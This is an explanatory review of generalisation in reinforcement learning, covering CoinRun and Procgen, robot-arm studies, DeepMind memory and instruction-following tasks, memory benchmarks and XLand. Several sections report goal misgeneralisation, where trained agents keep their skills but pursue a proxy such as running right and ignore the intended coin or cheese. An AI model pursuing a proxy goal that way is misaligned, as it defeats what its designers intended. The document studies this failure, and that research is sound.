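All four methods improved success on new levels, but dropout helped less than L2 regularisation. Combining the three methods other than dropout worked only slightly better than using one of them alone, which suggests that they correct much the same problem.

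Adding randomness to the agent's behaviour helped more than any of the four other methods. In one version, the game sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. In another, training rewarded the agent for keeping its choices less predictable. The two versions worked about equally well alone, but the researchers had little success combining them with the other methods.

Random actions probably help because they push the agent off its memorised path into situations where it needs a more general response. But Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents memorised mazes despite random starting points and randomly repeated actions.

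"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" shows the gains from regularisation only in graphs, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of each gain. The ranking is also not entirely fair, because the agents with added randomness or dropout trained for twice as long as those with the other methods. For comparison, switching from the small network to the deeper one at 500 training levels raised success on new levels by 9.7 percentage points, and training the deeper network on 2,000 levels instead of 500 raised it by a further 10.7.

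### Sixteen games

A result from one game may depend on that game's quirks, so Procgen, the subject of the 2019 study, combines CoinRun with 15 other games. Three are running, jumping or climbing games like CoinRun (Ninja, Climber and Jumper). Five involve finding a way through mazes, caves or dirt (Maze, Heist, Chaser, Miner and CaveFlyer), and four are mainly about hitting enemies (StarPilot, BossFight, Plunder and Dodgeball). In the other three, the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones (BigFish), collects fruit while steering through gaps in walls (FruitBot), or crosses a road and a river (Leaper).

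In every game, the program varies the backgrounds and the look of objects, along with features specific to that game. In Maze, for example, it generates a new layout of 3×3 to 25×25 cells. In BigFish it changes when and where the other fish appear, and in BossFight it changes the boss's health and attack pattern.

Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels of a game for 200 million steps, then testing on its full range of levels. An easier setting uses 200 levels and 25 million steps. Procgen soon became widely used. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a NeurIPS 2020 competition based on it, and *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the 200-level version common practice.

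The recommended training set of 500 levels is deliberately too small for agents to generalise fully. Cobbe and colleagues varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels and found that agents overfitted small sets in almost every game. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on unseen levels as on training levels. They chose 500 because agents begin to generalise near that number, which leaves room for a better method to show an improvement.

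In some games the gap at 500 levels was small only because the agents also played the training levels badly. Larger versions of IMPALA did better on new levels, while the small network from the CoinRun study almost completely failed to learn.

Another experiment imitated the way researchers had long trained agents on Atari games. The agent always played the levels in the same order, starting from the first and moving on only if it succeeded. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, which looked like steady progress. But when the researchers gave it levels in a random order, its scores showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

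### When the coin moves

In CoinRun, the deeper network trained on 16,000 levels performed almost equally well on training levels and new ones, so it had generalised by the usual measure. But the coin was at the far right in every level, so these scores could not distinguish going to the coin from just running right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguished between the two explanations. They trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then placed it at random reachable points in the test levels. The agents still dodged obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

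An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, which can look like partial success at finding it unless there is a baseline for comparison. In a replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a normally trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent, included to show how often a player would get the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done 3.6 percentage points better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

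The training levels all ended in a wall, so the agents might have learned to head for it. Langosco and colleagues also tested this possibility, by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The true rate of stopping at the wall is therefore unlikely to be above about 3%, so "move right" describes the policy better than "go to the wall".

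PPO also trains a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward from the current situation. The critic had learned something different from the policy. Over 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the permeable-wall test, its estimates were highest just before the agent passed through the wall. The policy therefore moved the agent right even when this took it away from where the critic's estimates were highest.

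### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than the intended goal. They contrast it with a failure of capability, where the agent gets stuck or moves aimlessly. Both failures give low scores, so an experimenter has to look at the agent's behaviour to tell them apart.

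They also propose a formal test based on the path τ that the agent takes. It compares how probable the path is if the agent is pursuing one of many possible goals R, and how probable it is if the agent is following one of many fixed tables of reactions d:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η is the weight given to each goal or table before seeing the path. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward in the new setting is low and p_agent is greater than p_device on average.

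The researchers checked this on paths they generated by rule on a 20×20 grid. Some paths led efficiently to the goal's former location. For these, the negative logarithms of the probabilities were 14.1 for the goal explanation and 30 for the table of reactions, which makes the goal explanation about eight million times as probable (e^15.9). Other paths imitated an agent that had memorised one route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere. For these, the values were 72 and 69, so the table of reactions was about 20 times as probable (e³).

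The test gave the right answer in both cases, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Langosco and colleagues did not apply it to CoinRun, and based their diagnosis there on watching where the agents go. That seems sufficient here, because an agent that crosses a level of obstacles and misses a coin on the way has clearly kept its skills.

### The number of levels and what varies between them

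More levels of the same kind would not have helped, because running right and going to the coin led to the same reward in every training level. Suppose the coin and the end wall can each be in any of ten places. There are 100 combinations, but if the coin is always beside the wall, only ten occur. A million levels would contain the same ten combinations as a few hundred. Adding levels covers more of what the program can produce, but it doesn't change which features vary independently, because the program's rules determine that.

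When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (2,000 levels for a training set of 100,000), the agents became much better at getting the moved coin. Higher percentages helped more.

This is surprising, because a policy that ignores the coin loses little reward when the coin is moved in only 2% of the training levels. If the policy gets a moved coin by accident 59% of the time, it misses the coin in 41% of those levels, which costs it about 0.8% of all the reward available. That loss was still enough to change the policy, perhaps because missed coins were among the few mistakes the agents still made.

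In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere in it, even though they had never seen one in the first 80%. The coin's position had varied enough in training to make going to the coin a better rule than running to the end.

The amount of variation an agent needs depends on the game, however. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a larger region around the corner during training improved the results, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

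Features other than position can also be tied to reward. In another game, agents earned reward by opening chests with keys. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so agents needed every key to earn the most reward. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. They sometimes tried to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

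In another maze experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. This shows that colour mattered more to its policy than shape, but the choice is hard to call an error, because nothing in training indicated whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

Procgen's designers tried to make the levels as diverse as possible, but CoinRun's coin stayed at the right-hand end. A team that cannot change the training levels can still change the test levels. Moving the coin in a few hundred test levels would have revealed the problem.

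### More scenes in simulated robot training

Two studies from 2026 apply these questions to robot arms. Both start with a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements. They then train it further with reinforcement learning in simulation. Since the model has already learned from many recordings of robots, these studies measure how well the additional training generalizes, rather than what an agent learns from scratch.

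Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, generated 100 scenes with different objects and backgrounds. In each scene, the robot has to pick up the object named in an instruction and place it on another, with distracting objects nearby. The researchers randomly split the scenes in half, trained on 1 to 50 scenes from one half, and tested on the other. They repeated this with three different splits. The figures are average success rates in per cent, and the gap is in percentage points.

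| Training scenes | Success on training scenes | Success on unseen scenes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained model) | – | 9.6 | – |
| 1 | 94.3 | 53.2 | 41.1 |
| 3 | 88.7 | 61.3 | 27.4 |
| 10 | 87.0 | 72.4 | 14.6 |
| 25 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 80.5 | 77.9 | 2.6 |

When the number of training scenes increased from 1 to 50, success on unseen scenes rose by 24.7 points, but success on the training scenes fell by 13.8 points. Over a third of the reduction in the gap between the two therefore came from lower success on the training scenes, an effect that Choi and colleagues warn about.

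Choi and colleagues attribute the fall to their fixed computing budget. Every run collected the same amount of experience, so a robot trained on 50 scenes got a fiftieth as much practice in each as a robot trained on one. This may also explain why success on unseen scenes barely rose after 25 training scenes. They think larger training batches might help but consider them impractical, so it is unclear whether adding scenes would have kept raising success with a larger budget.

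In this study, a scene is a set of objects and a background. Within each scene, the researchers also randomised the lighting and the positions of the camera, robot and objects. One scene therefore gave many configurations, so a count of 25 scenes is not directly comparable to the thousands of levels that CoinRun agents need. The pretraining may also have reduced the number of scenes needed.

Both halves are random samples from one scene generator, although Choi and colleagues call the unseen half out-of-distribution. Scenes built with objects from other sources were harder. The average success rate peaked at 62.7% on 18 scenes made from scanned real objects and at 63.3% on 25 scenes made with a different object generator, both about 15 points below the best result on unseen scenes from the original generator.

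One comparison keeps the number of training scenes at three. A robot trained on handmade scenes succeeded in 96.7% of attempts in those scenes but only 36.5% in unseen generated scenes, where robots trained on generated scenes succeeded in 61.3%. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that the handmade scenes covered less variety. However, the test scenes came from the same generator as the second group's training scenes, which gave that group an advantage. In scenes with objects from the other generator, the robot trained on handmade scenes scored 38.4% and the others 50.0%, so about half of the 25-point gap remained. This is better evidence that how much a robot learns from three scenes can depend on which scenes they are, though the result for the handmade scenes appears to come from a single run.

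The researchers also ran real-world tests of a robot trained on all 100 simulated scenes, with ten attempts at each of 12 table-top set-ups. It succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 21.7% for the pretrained model. Some of the real objects, such as a screwdriver, had not appeared in training.

### New objects and new tasks

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested transfer to new objects as well as new scenes. Their robot had to grasp and lift household objects in simulated homes. They counted each pairing of an instruction and a scene as a separate task and trained on between 1 and 144 tasks. The pretrained model succeeded in about 30% of attempts at the training tasks.

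With only one training task, the robot got worse at lifting unseen objects and improved at most modestly in unseen scenes. With more tasks, the best training method raised success by up to 58 percentage points in unseen scenes with familiar objects, and by up to 39 points with unseen objects. The two methods that transferred well trained a critic to judge possible movements. Retraining the model on its own successful attempts transferred much less.

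These gains come from more data as well as more diversity. Korniak and colleagues collected 200 attempts per task, so the run with 144 tasks had 28,800 attempts and a run with one task had 200. Choi and colleagues kept total experience constant, so their study measures the effect of extra scenes more cleanly.

In a smaller experiment, Korniak and colleagues varied scenes and objects separately. Training on one object in eight scenes gave a lead of 6.6 points in unseen scenes, while training on eight objects in one scene each gave a lead of 9.4 points on unseen objects. Both sets had eight training tasks, so the difference must come from what varied. Varying the objects was more useful overall, probably because a new object can require a new grip, while a new scene mostly changes the camera image.

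Even the gains on unseen objects may have depended on similarity to the training objects. One method kept the pretrained model unchanged and used the critic to choose among 32 suggested movements. Its success rate with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% when the training set grew to 144 tasks, which added soap dispensers and other bottle-like objects. The larger set also contained more data, so the similarity is only a plausible explanation for the improvement.

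Korniak and colleagues found no such transfer in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks that often differ in their layouts, movements and goals. They trained on up to 64 of these tasks with two of their methods, and neither raised success on unseen tasks above that of the pretrained model. One method, retraining on successful attempts, made the robot substantially worse at unseen tasks, while the other, choosing movements with a critic, did little harm. They did not include their strongest method in this test, and it may do better.

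## Memory and instruction tasks with values or combinations withheld

A new game level usually differs from the training levels in many ways at once, so a low score doesn't show which difference caused it. In 2019 two teams at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, decided in advance what would be new in the test. One team trained agents on a set of memory tasks and withheld certain delays, arena sizes and numbers of objects from training. The other taught agents to follow written instructions and withheld certain pairings of verbs and objects.

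### Thirteen memory tasks

*Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (Fortunato, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduces 13 tasks, several of them based on psychology experiments. In four tasks, the agent looks at images on a screen in a simulated laboratory. In another four, it walks from one room to a nearly identical one and must identify what changed. Four more are navigation tasks in which, each time the agent reaches the goal, the simulator moves it to a random place and it must find its way back. In the last task, the agent sees pairs of objects from a hidden ranking and then must choose between two that it never saw together.

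In Change Detection, one of the laboratory tasks, the agent sees a coloured pattern, waits, and then sees a second pattern. It should look right if the pattern has changed and left if it has not. An episode contains many trials. The table shows which delays and colours the agents trained on and which the researchers kept for the two held-out sets.

| Set | Delays | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Training, short | 2, 4, 8 | amethyst, caramel, honeydew, jade, mallow |
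| Training, long | 64, 128 | the same five |
| Held out, inside the range | 16, 32 | yellow, lime, pink, sky, violet |
| Held out, beyond the range | 130, 150, 200, 250 | the same five new colours |

Fortunato and colleagues list these delays in seconds, but the real unit must be much shorter, because an episode lasts at most 300 seconds and people scored nearly 50 points in one.

The other tasks follow the same plan. In one of the spot-the-difference tasks, for example, the agent trained with 2, 3, 5 or 6 objects, and the held-out sets had 4 and 7. Most of the navigation arenas measured 10×10 or 20×20 in training, and 15×15 or 25×25 in the tests.

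### What each part of the agent's memory does

The full agent has three components that affect its memory. The first is an LSTM, a network layer that carries a fixed-length list of numbers from one step to the next and learns how much of it to keep, erase or replace. Fortunato and colleagues treat the LSTM as working memory. Without it, the agent has a feedforward network, which carries nothing over between steps.

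The second component is an episodic store, which saves a record of every step: a summary of the image and the state of the LSTM. It holds 1,024 or 2,048 steps, overwrites the oldest record when it is full, and starts empty in each episode. To read from it, the agent computes a query from what it sees now, finds the ten stored records closest to the query, and averages their contents $v_j$ with weights that shrink with distance:

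$$m = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j \propto \frac{1}{\epsilon + d_j^2}$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance between the query and record $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If only two records were used, at distances 1 and 2, their weights would be about 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can therefore retrieve a scene from 500 steps ago almost unchanged if the current image resembles it, whereas an LSTM would have had to preserve the scene through 500 updates.

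The third component operates only during training. The agent uses its LSTM state to distinguish the images that came next from decoys taken from other moments in the same episode. This encourages the network to store information about its surroundings even when no reward depends on it yet. Some runs used reconstruction instead, in which the network reproduces the current image and the most recent reward and action.

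Change Detection shows how much the extra exercise can matter. The figures are average points per episode.

| Agent | Training | Inside the range | Beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward only | 26.4 | 24.2 | 24.7 |
| LSTM | 26.4 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| LSTM and store | 26.2 | 24.8 | 24.6 |
| LSTM and prediction | 48.4 | 41.4 | 42.7 |
| All three | 49.1 | 42.2 | 43.0 |
| People | 47.6 | 48.8 | 46.8 |

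The feedforward agent can't remember the first pattern, so its score of about 25 is what an agent would get by guessing. The plain LSTM did no better. The same LSTM came close to a perfect score when it was also trained on prediction, so it had enough capacity for the task but hadn't learned what to store from reward alone.

### Which removals hurt

To compare tasks with different scoring, Fortunato and colleagues converted each result to a scale on which random actions score 0 and people score 100:

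$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

The table gives averages over all 13 tasks.

| Agent | Training | Inside the range | Beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three components | 92.9 | 56.2 | 52.6 |
| Reconstruction instead of prediction | 82.2 | 54.2 | 51.4 |
| Without prediction | 78.7 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| Without the store | 77.6 | 42.7 | 37.7 |
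| Without the LSTM | 62.6 | 45.4 | 41.3 |
| LSTM only | 73.0 | 40.2 | 35.6 |
| Feedforward only | 33.9 | 23.0 | 19.7 |

Removing the LSTM reduced the full agent's performance in training the most, by about 30 points. Removing the store reduced performance on the held-out sets the most, by about 14 points inside the range and 15 beyond it. These differences are somewhat uncertain because each figure comes from three training runs and most have standard errors of 4 to 7 points.

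In the basic spot-the-difference task, the LSTM alone chose correctly in 46% of episodes, about the same as picking one of the two blocks at random. It chose correctly in 47% with the store, 54% with prediction, and 90% with both. Stored records are of little use if they omit details needed later, and prediction may have taught the network to include those details. More memory did not always help, however. In a task that required remembering a digit and then where it appeared, the LSTM alone scored 37 points and the full agent 24, compared with 50 for people.

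The scale also makes weak agents look better than they are. Random actions earn 0 points in Change Detection, presumably because an agent that looks around at random rarely completes a trial, so the feedforward agent gets about half the human score just by guessing. The same happens in the task where the agent has to notice that a block now moves differently. Most agents, including the full one, picked correctly in about 45% of episodes, in training and on both held-out sets. They had almost no generalisation gap, but they probably could not do the task.

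### Why the scores fell inside the trained range

The full agent's average score fell 37 points from training to the held-out set inside the training range, and less than 4 points further on the set outside it. Fortunato and colleagues correctly note that extrapolation degraded performance more, but the size of the first drop is more surprising, because an agent that can remember a pattern over a delay of 128 should have no trouble with a delay of 32.

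The most likely reason is that both held-out sets also changed what the agent saw. Change Detection used five new colours, and the full agent lost about 7 points inside the range of delays and 6 beyond it. If longer delays had caused the drop, the agent should have lost more beyond the range.

In three of the four navigation tasks, the goal was always in the northwest or southeast quarter of the arena during training, and always in one of the other two quarters during tests. In the task with buildings and an invisible goal, the full agent reached the goal 30.5 times per episode in training, 2.4 times in a middle-sized test arena within the training range of sizes, and 1.1 times in one outside that range. People reached it 17.4, 12.4 and 4.9 times, so the middle-sized arena was only moderately harder. The agent probably did badly there because it had learned to search the two quarters where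 the goal had always been. CoinRun's agents failed in much the same way, running right because the coin had always been there in training.

Two further test sets would have separated the explanations. One would combine trained sizes with new colours or goal positions, and the other would combine new sizes with trained colours or goal positions. Fortunato and colleagues left out both because, they said, neither has a clear interpretation in terms of generalisation. That seems wrong to me, because without these sets we can't tell how much of the fall came from each change.

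The researchers' choice of scores also slightly exaggerates the gap. For each run, they took the training and held-out scores from the moment when the training score peaked. That peak is partly luck, which raises the training score but not the held-out scores.

Forgetting may not explain even the larger drops in score beyond the range. In the digit task, the LSTM agent's score fell 30%, from 25.1 inside the range to 17.5 beyond it. The feedforward agent's score fell 31%, from 12.2 to 8.4, although that agent had no memory. Perhaps both agents completed fewer trials when the delays were long.

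The task with several objects gives better evidence of a limit on memory. The full agent found the changed object in 69% of training episodes, 27% of episodes with four objects and 10% of those with seven. If the agent gets one choice, guessing would succeed 25% of the time with four objects and 14% with seven. The agent therefore did no better than guessing on either held-out set, while people made no errors. It had trained on five and six objects, so the number of objects alone can't explain its failure with four.

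### New pairings of verbs and objects

In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, the second DeepMind team (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents can combine words they learned separately. They trained an agent to follow short written instructions in a simulated 3D room. One of the agent's networks processes images, another processes the instruction word by word, and an LSTM combines the two over time. The agent has 26 actions for moving, looking around and handling objects.

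In the first experiment, the agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only about 30 of them. To find an object, the agent had to come within two metres and keep looking at it. To lift one, the agent had to hold it more than half a metre up for two seconds. In the test, the agent had to lift 12 objects, such as a helicopter, that it had only practised finding. A second object was always in the room as a distraction. The agent succeeded almost every time.

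In a harder experiment, the agent had to put an object on a bed or a tray. It had practised lifting all the small objects but placing only 20 of them. It then put the other ten where instructed in over 90% of attempts. Each placement takes dozens of actions, including steering the object over the bed-head. But Hill and colleagues point out that lifting an object in this simulator works in much the same way whatever its shape. Once the agent knows which object is the helicopter, it can lift it with the same movements it uses to lift a mug.

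### More words help with "not"

Negation was much harder. In a room with a box and one other object, an agent told to find something that is "not a box" should go to the other object. The agent practised finding every object by name but heard "not" with only some of the names, and was then tested on "not" with eight others.

| Names trained with "not" | Success in training | Success with new names |
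|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

The agent trained with six names did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. When told to find something that was not a racket, it tended to go to the racket. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned each negated name as a label for a particular group of training objects. Its training had also used "racket" only in instructions to find one, which may have biased it toward the racket.

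As with levels in CoinRun, training on more names helped the agent generalise. The first two sets are a fair test of this, because the set of 40 contains all six names from the smallest set. The set of 100, however, shares only nine names with the set of 40 and includes many pieces of furniture and household appliances. The last rise, from 60% to 78%, could therefore come partly from the kinds of objects rather than their number.

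### Grid worlds, 3D worlds and the agent's point of view

Hill and colleagues next gave agents the same putting task in the 3D room and in a flat 9×9 grid seen from above, where the agent lifts an object by stepping onto it. In both worlds, the agent learned to put three objects on a bed and to lift seven others, and was then tested on putting those seven on the bed. The figures are averages over five trained agents, with standard deviations.

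| World | Success in training | Success with new pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view | 99% | 40 ± 14% |
| Grid, view centred on the agent | 93% | 60 ± 14% |
| 3D room, first-person view | 99% | 63 ± 6% |

The agents learned the task equally well in the grid and the 3D room but generalised much better in the 3D room. When the researchers centred the grid view on the agent, the agents generalised almost as well there as in the 3D room. The graphics and physics of the 3D room therefore seem to matter less than the point of view. In an easier task, finding objects by colour and shape, agents scored 97% in the 3D world and 91% in the grid, a difference that could easily be chance.

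The centred view also hides part of the room, which might have forced the agent to develop a better memory. Hill and colleagues checked this by enlarging the view so that the whole room stayed visible. Success remained at 64%, so hiding squares was not what helped. They also checked whether agents with the fixed view did badly because carried objects covered them, but making the agent visible behind the object didn't help.

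Their preferred explanation has two parts. A centred view always keeps the agent in the same place in the image, so walking two squares left to the bed looks similar anywhere in the room. A moving first-person view also shows each object from many distances and angles, which works like adding varied copies of the training images.

To test the second part, the researchers compared an agent with a classifier, a network of almost the same design that takes a single still image and outputs "left" or "right". Both learned to pick out objects by colour and shape. The agent succeeded every time on new combinations, while the classifier succeeded 80% of the time.

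This comparison leaves several explanations open. The agent could walk up to the objects and look again during the test as well as in training, so it may have had a better view when it made its choice. The classifier reached only 95% in training, and Hill and colleagues suggest that it had trouble seeing distant objects. The agent also learned from rewards, while the classifier learned from correct answers. A better test would train a classifier on many frames from the agent's walks and test it on single images. If it did much better than 80%, the variety of views in training would be the likely reason.

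The two parts of the explanation also conflict, because centring the view in the grid makes different situations look more alike, which reduces variety. The grid results therefore support the idea that a constant position makes learning easier, but provide little evidence about whether varied views help.

The regular language of the instructions may also have taught the agent to treat words as separate parts. Hill and colleagues tried a grid task where the agent could work out from its first reward which kind of object to collect. Agents without instructions still did well above chance on new combinations of colour and shape, so language can't be the only cause.

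In *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) later tested instructions in a grid world and concluded that neural networks struggle with new combinations of familiar words. This fits the finding that grids make such generalisation harder, but their instructions also differed from the earlier ones, so the grid may not explain the difficulty.

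### Why success beyond the range is stronger evidence

Hill and colleagues concede that their results can always be described as interpolation, and that description fits the colour and shape task well. The task had ten colours and ten shapes. The agent trained on 96 of the 100 combinations and was tested on the other four: a hat and an ice lolly, each in red and green. In training it had seen hats in eight other colours and red on eight other shapes. A network that scores colour and shape separately and adds the two scores would pass the test without any more general grasp of how words combine.

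For delays, two hypothetical agents illustrate the difference. One remembers a pattern perfectly. The other's memory fades by 1% per step and stays readable while at least 20% is left. After 128 steps, the longest training delay, the second agent retains 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%, so both agents pass every training trial. Both also pass at a withheld delay of 32 steps, inside the training range, where the second agent retains 72%. The second agent starts to fail only after about 160 steps.

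No test inside the range can separate these two memories, because a memory that lasts 128 steps also lasts 32. With the delays used in Change Detection, the fading memory would pass at 130 and 150 steps and fail at 200 and 250, so a good score just beyond the range, at 130, would be almost no evidence of a lasting memory.

Tests on withheld values inside the training range can still catch agents that have memorised the particular values they were trained on. New pairings can also be demanding, as the results for negation show.

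### Memory benchmarks since 2025

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) has the closest recent counterpart to the 2019 split. In its Endless T-Maze, the agent walks along a series of corridors. A signal at the start of each corridor indicates which way to turn at the end, so the agent has to replace the old signal with the new one every time. Shchendrigin and colleagues vary the length and number of corridors and test agents on values above and below those used in training.

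They use "interpolation" to mean testing with shorter or fewer corridors than in training, rather than with values between two trained ones. Using fewer corridors is a very weak test, because an agent that gets through ten corridors has already got through the first three.

An agent with an LSTM did best. It succeeded in at least 98% of episodes whenever the corridors varied in length, and it had some success with corridors of up to 10 steps after training on lengths up to 5. An agent whose memory fades at set rates also completed mazes of ten corridors every time when each corridor was exactly five steps long, but never when the lengths varied between one and five, probably because it had learned something that depended on the exact timing. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, did little better than guessing in most of the mazes.

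The exact scores deserve some caution. Shchendrigin and colleagues report ten training runs per result, but some standard errors reach 0.31. The standard error of ten success rates between 0 and 1 can't exceed about 0.17, so those results probably come from about three runs.

In their other environment, Color-Cubes, the agent has to remember which cube has which colour while cubes jump to new places. All the agents scored zero on the two harder levels, which have three cubes on a 5×5 grid. They had trained on these levels, so the scores reflect a failure to learn the task rather than a failure to generalise.

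*ELMUR* (Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) reports 100% success in T-mazes with corridors of up to a million steps. Its transformer writes to a fixed number of memory slots and learns by imitating demonstrations instead of by trial and error. The model only has to remember one left-or-right signal, so the result does not show how much the memory can hold.

*Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) presents simulated robot tasks, some of which require the robot to remember colours. Two reinforcement learning agents' success rates fell to near zero when the number of colours rose to five or nine. Cherepanov and colleagues tested their agent on 23 tasks from this benchmark. It had the best success rate on 21 of them and raised overall success by about 70% compared with the strongest earlier method.

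Tests for agents built on language models often divide the material differently. *MemQ* (2026) lets such agents build a memory on one part of each benchmark and tests them on the rest. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) uses a benchmark with separate parts for retrieving facts, learning during the session, understanding long texts and forgetting outdated information. These divisions don't measure how well an agent's memory generalizes beyond the values it trained on.

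Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, tested agents on new room layouts and mazes, first for the 500 steps used in training and then for 4,000. In one task, the agent repeatedly has to find a key and a door in a dark room, so it helps to remember where they are. The agent's weights stay fixed, so it adapts only through its memory. Agents that kept a growing record of their experience got worse over the longer run. The paper's own agent, which keeps at most the last 32 steps and a short summary of everything earlier, maintained its performance and finished ahead of the others.

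A small memory may have an advantage here because it keeps the longer run closer to training conditions. An agent that keeps everything has eight times as many records at step 4,000 as it ever had in training. An agent with a fixed memory has about the same amount to read as in training, although it has rewritten its summary about 125 times instead of 15.

Wang and colleagues also altered the summary directly. Erasing it removed its benefit, and replacing it with a summary from another task made the agent behave as if it were in that task. This is much better evidence that the agent uses its memory than a high score alone. But the longer runs cover only two of the four benchmarks, and the dark room was the same size in training and testing, so these runs tested how long the memory lasts but not whether it works in a larger room.

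## XLand: training on generated games and testing on hand-written ones

The DeepMind teams of 2019 withheld a few values or word pairings from tasks they had designed one by one. DeepMind's later 3D environment, XLand, generates entire games. DeepMind (2021) presented XLand as a step beyond systems like AlphaZero, which had to train separately on each board game.

Two studies trained agents in XLand. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an agent could play new games on the first attempt. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added hidden rules and tested whether an agent got better at a new game over several attempts.

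### Building one task

A task starts with a world, which a program builds by fitting together floors, ramps and walls and then placing objects among them. Each object is black, purple or yellow and has one of four shapes, such as a cube or a pyramid. Suppose the program produces a low floor with a yellow sphere on it, and a ramp leading up to a platform with a purple pyramid and a black pyramid.

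Next comes the goal, which consists of relations such as "near", "on", "see" and "hold". If the goal is near(yellow sphere, purple pyramid), the player earns one point at every step in which the two objects are close together, so it should carry the sphere up the ramp and leave it beside the pyramid. A goal can also offer several options, each a list of relations that must all be true:

$$r(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s)$$

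Here φ_ij(s) is 1 if relation j of option i is true in situation s, and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 1 only if every relation in an option is true, so the maximum is 1 if at least one option has all its relations true.

Other players can share the world and have their own goals. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is to avoid being seen by the seeker. The 2021 games last 900 steps, or two minutes. The agent gets a camera image, a signal from any object it is holding, and its own goal, but not its reward or the other players' goals.

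The 2023 version adds rules that transform objects. Suppose the goal is now hold(black cube), but the world has no black cube. One rule replaces a yellow sphere and a purple pyramid with a black cube when they touch. Another replaces the yellow sphere and a black pyramid with a purple sphere, which is useless for this goal. A player who tries the black pyramid first loses the yellow sphere and can no longer make the black cube. The generator can also hide all or part of a rule, so that the player has to discover it by experimenting.

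### Selecting tasks by difficulty

XLand can express more than 10³⁷ two-player games, and an untrained agent would learn nothing from most of them because it would never score. Stooke and colleagues therefore tested each proposed task before training on it. The current agent played ten episodes, and so did a policy that moved at random. The task entered training only if it met three conditions, which the paper illustrates with example thresholds:

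- the agent beat the random policy by at least 2 points in all ten episodes, so the task was not too hard
- the agent never scored more than 450 of the possible 900 points, so it still had something to learn
- the random policy averaged less than 5 points, so the task required some skill

The thresholds changed during training. Several agents trained in parallel, and when one clearly outperformed another on a separate set of validation tasks, its network and thresholds replaced the weaker agent's, with small random changes to the thresholds. The process ran for five generations. In each generation after the first, agents began by imitating the best agent from the previous generation.

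Without this selection, the score that an agent reached or exceeded on 90% of games fell by about 65%. But the first condition also excludes from training any kind of task on which the agent always scores zero. The agent can learn such a task only if practice on easier ones happens to produce a first success.

### Withheld games and normalised scores

The test set had 11,746 tasks, made by combining each of 1,678 world-game pairs with each of seven other players. Stooke and colleagues kept these worlds and games out of training, along with 42 games they wrote by hand.

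Points cannot be compared between games, since one goal may be true from the start and another may take a minute to reach. The researchers therefore divided the agent's score on each goal by the best score that any mixture of a fixed group of earlier agents could achieve on it. They reported percentiles rather than an average, because excellent scores in some games can raise an average even when the agent fails in others.

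The final agent reached at least 82% of the reference score on nine games in ten (its tenth percentile), and its median was 112%. Scores can exceed 100% because the reference is the best score among the earlier agents, so the median shows progress over them but not how close the agent came to perfect play.

The agent also earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks. This standard is easy to meet, because one rewarded step out of 900 counts, and random movement would sometimes produce one. Stooke and colleagues examined the remaining tasks, judged them impossible for people too, and concluded that the agent scored in every test task that a person could solve. Nearly all of the remaining tasks required the agent to make another player move onto a particular floor or hold an object.

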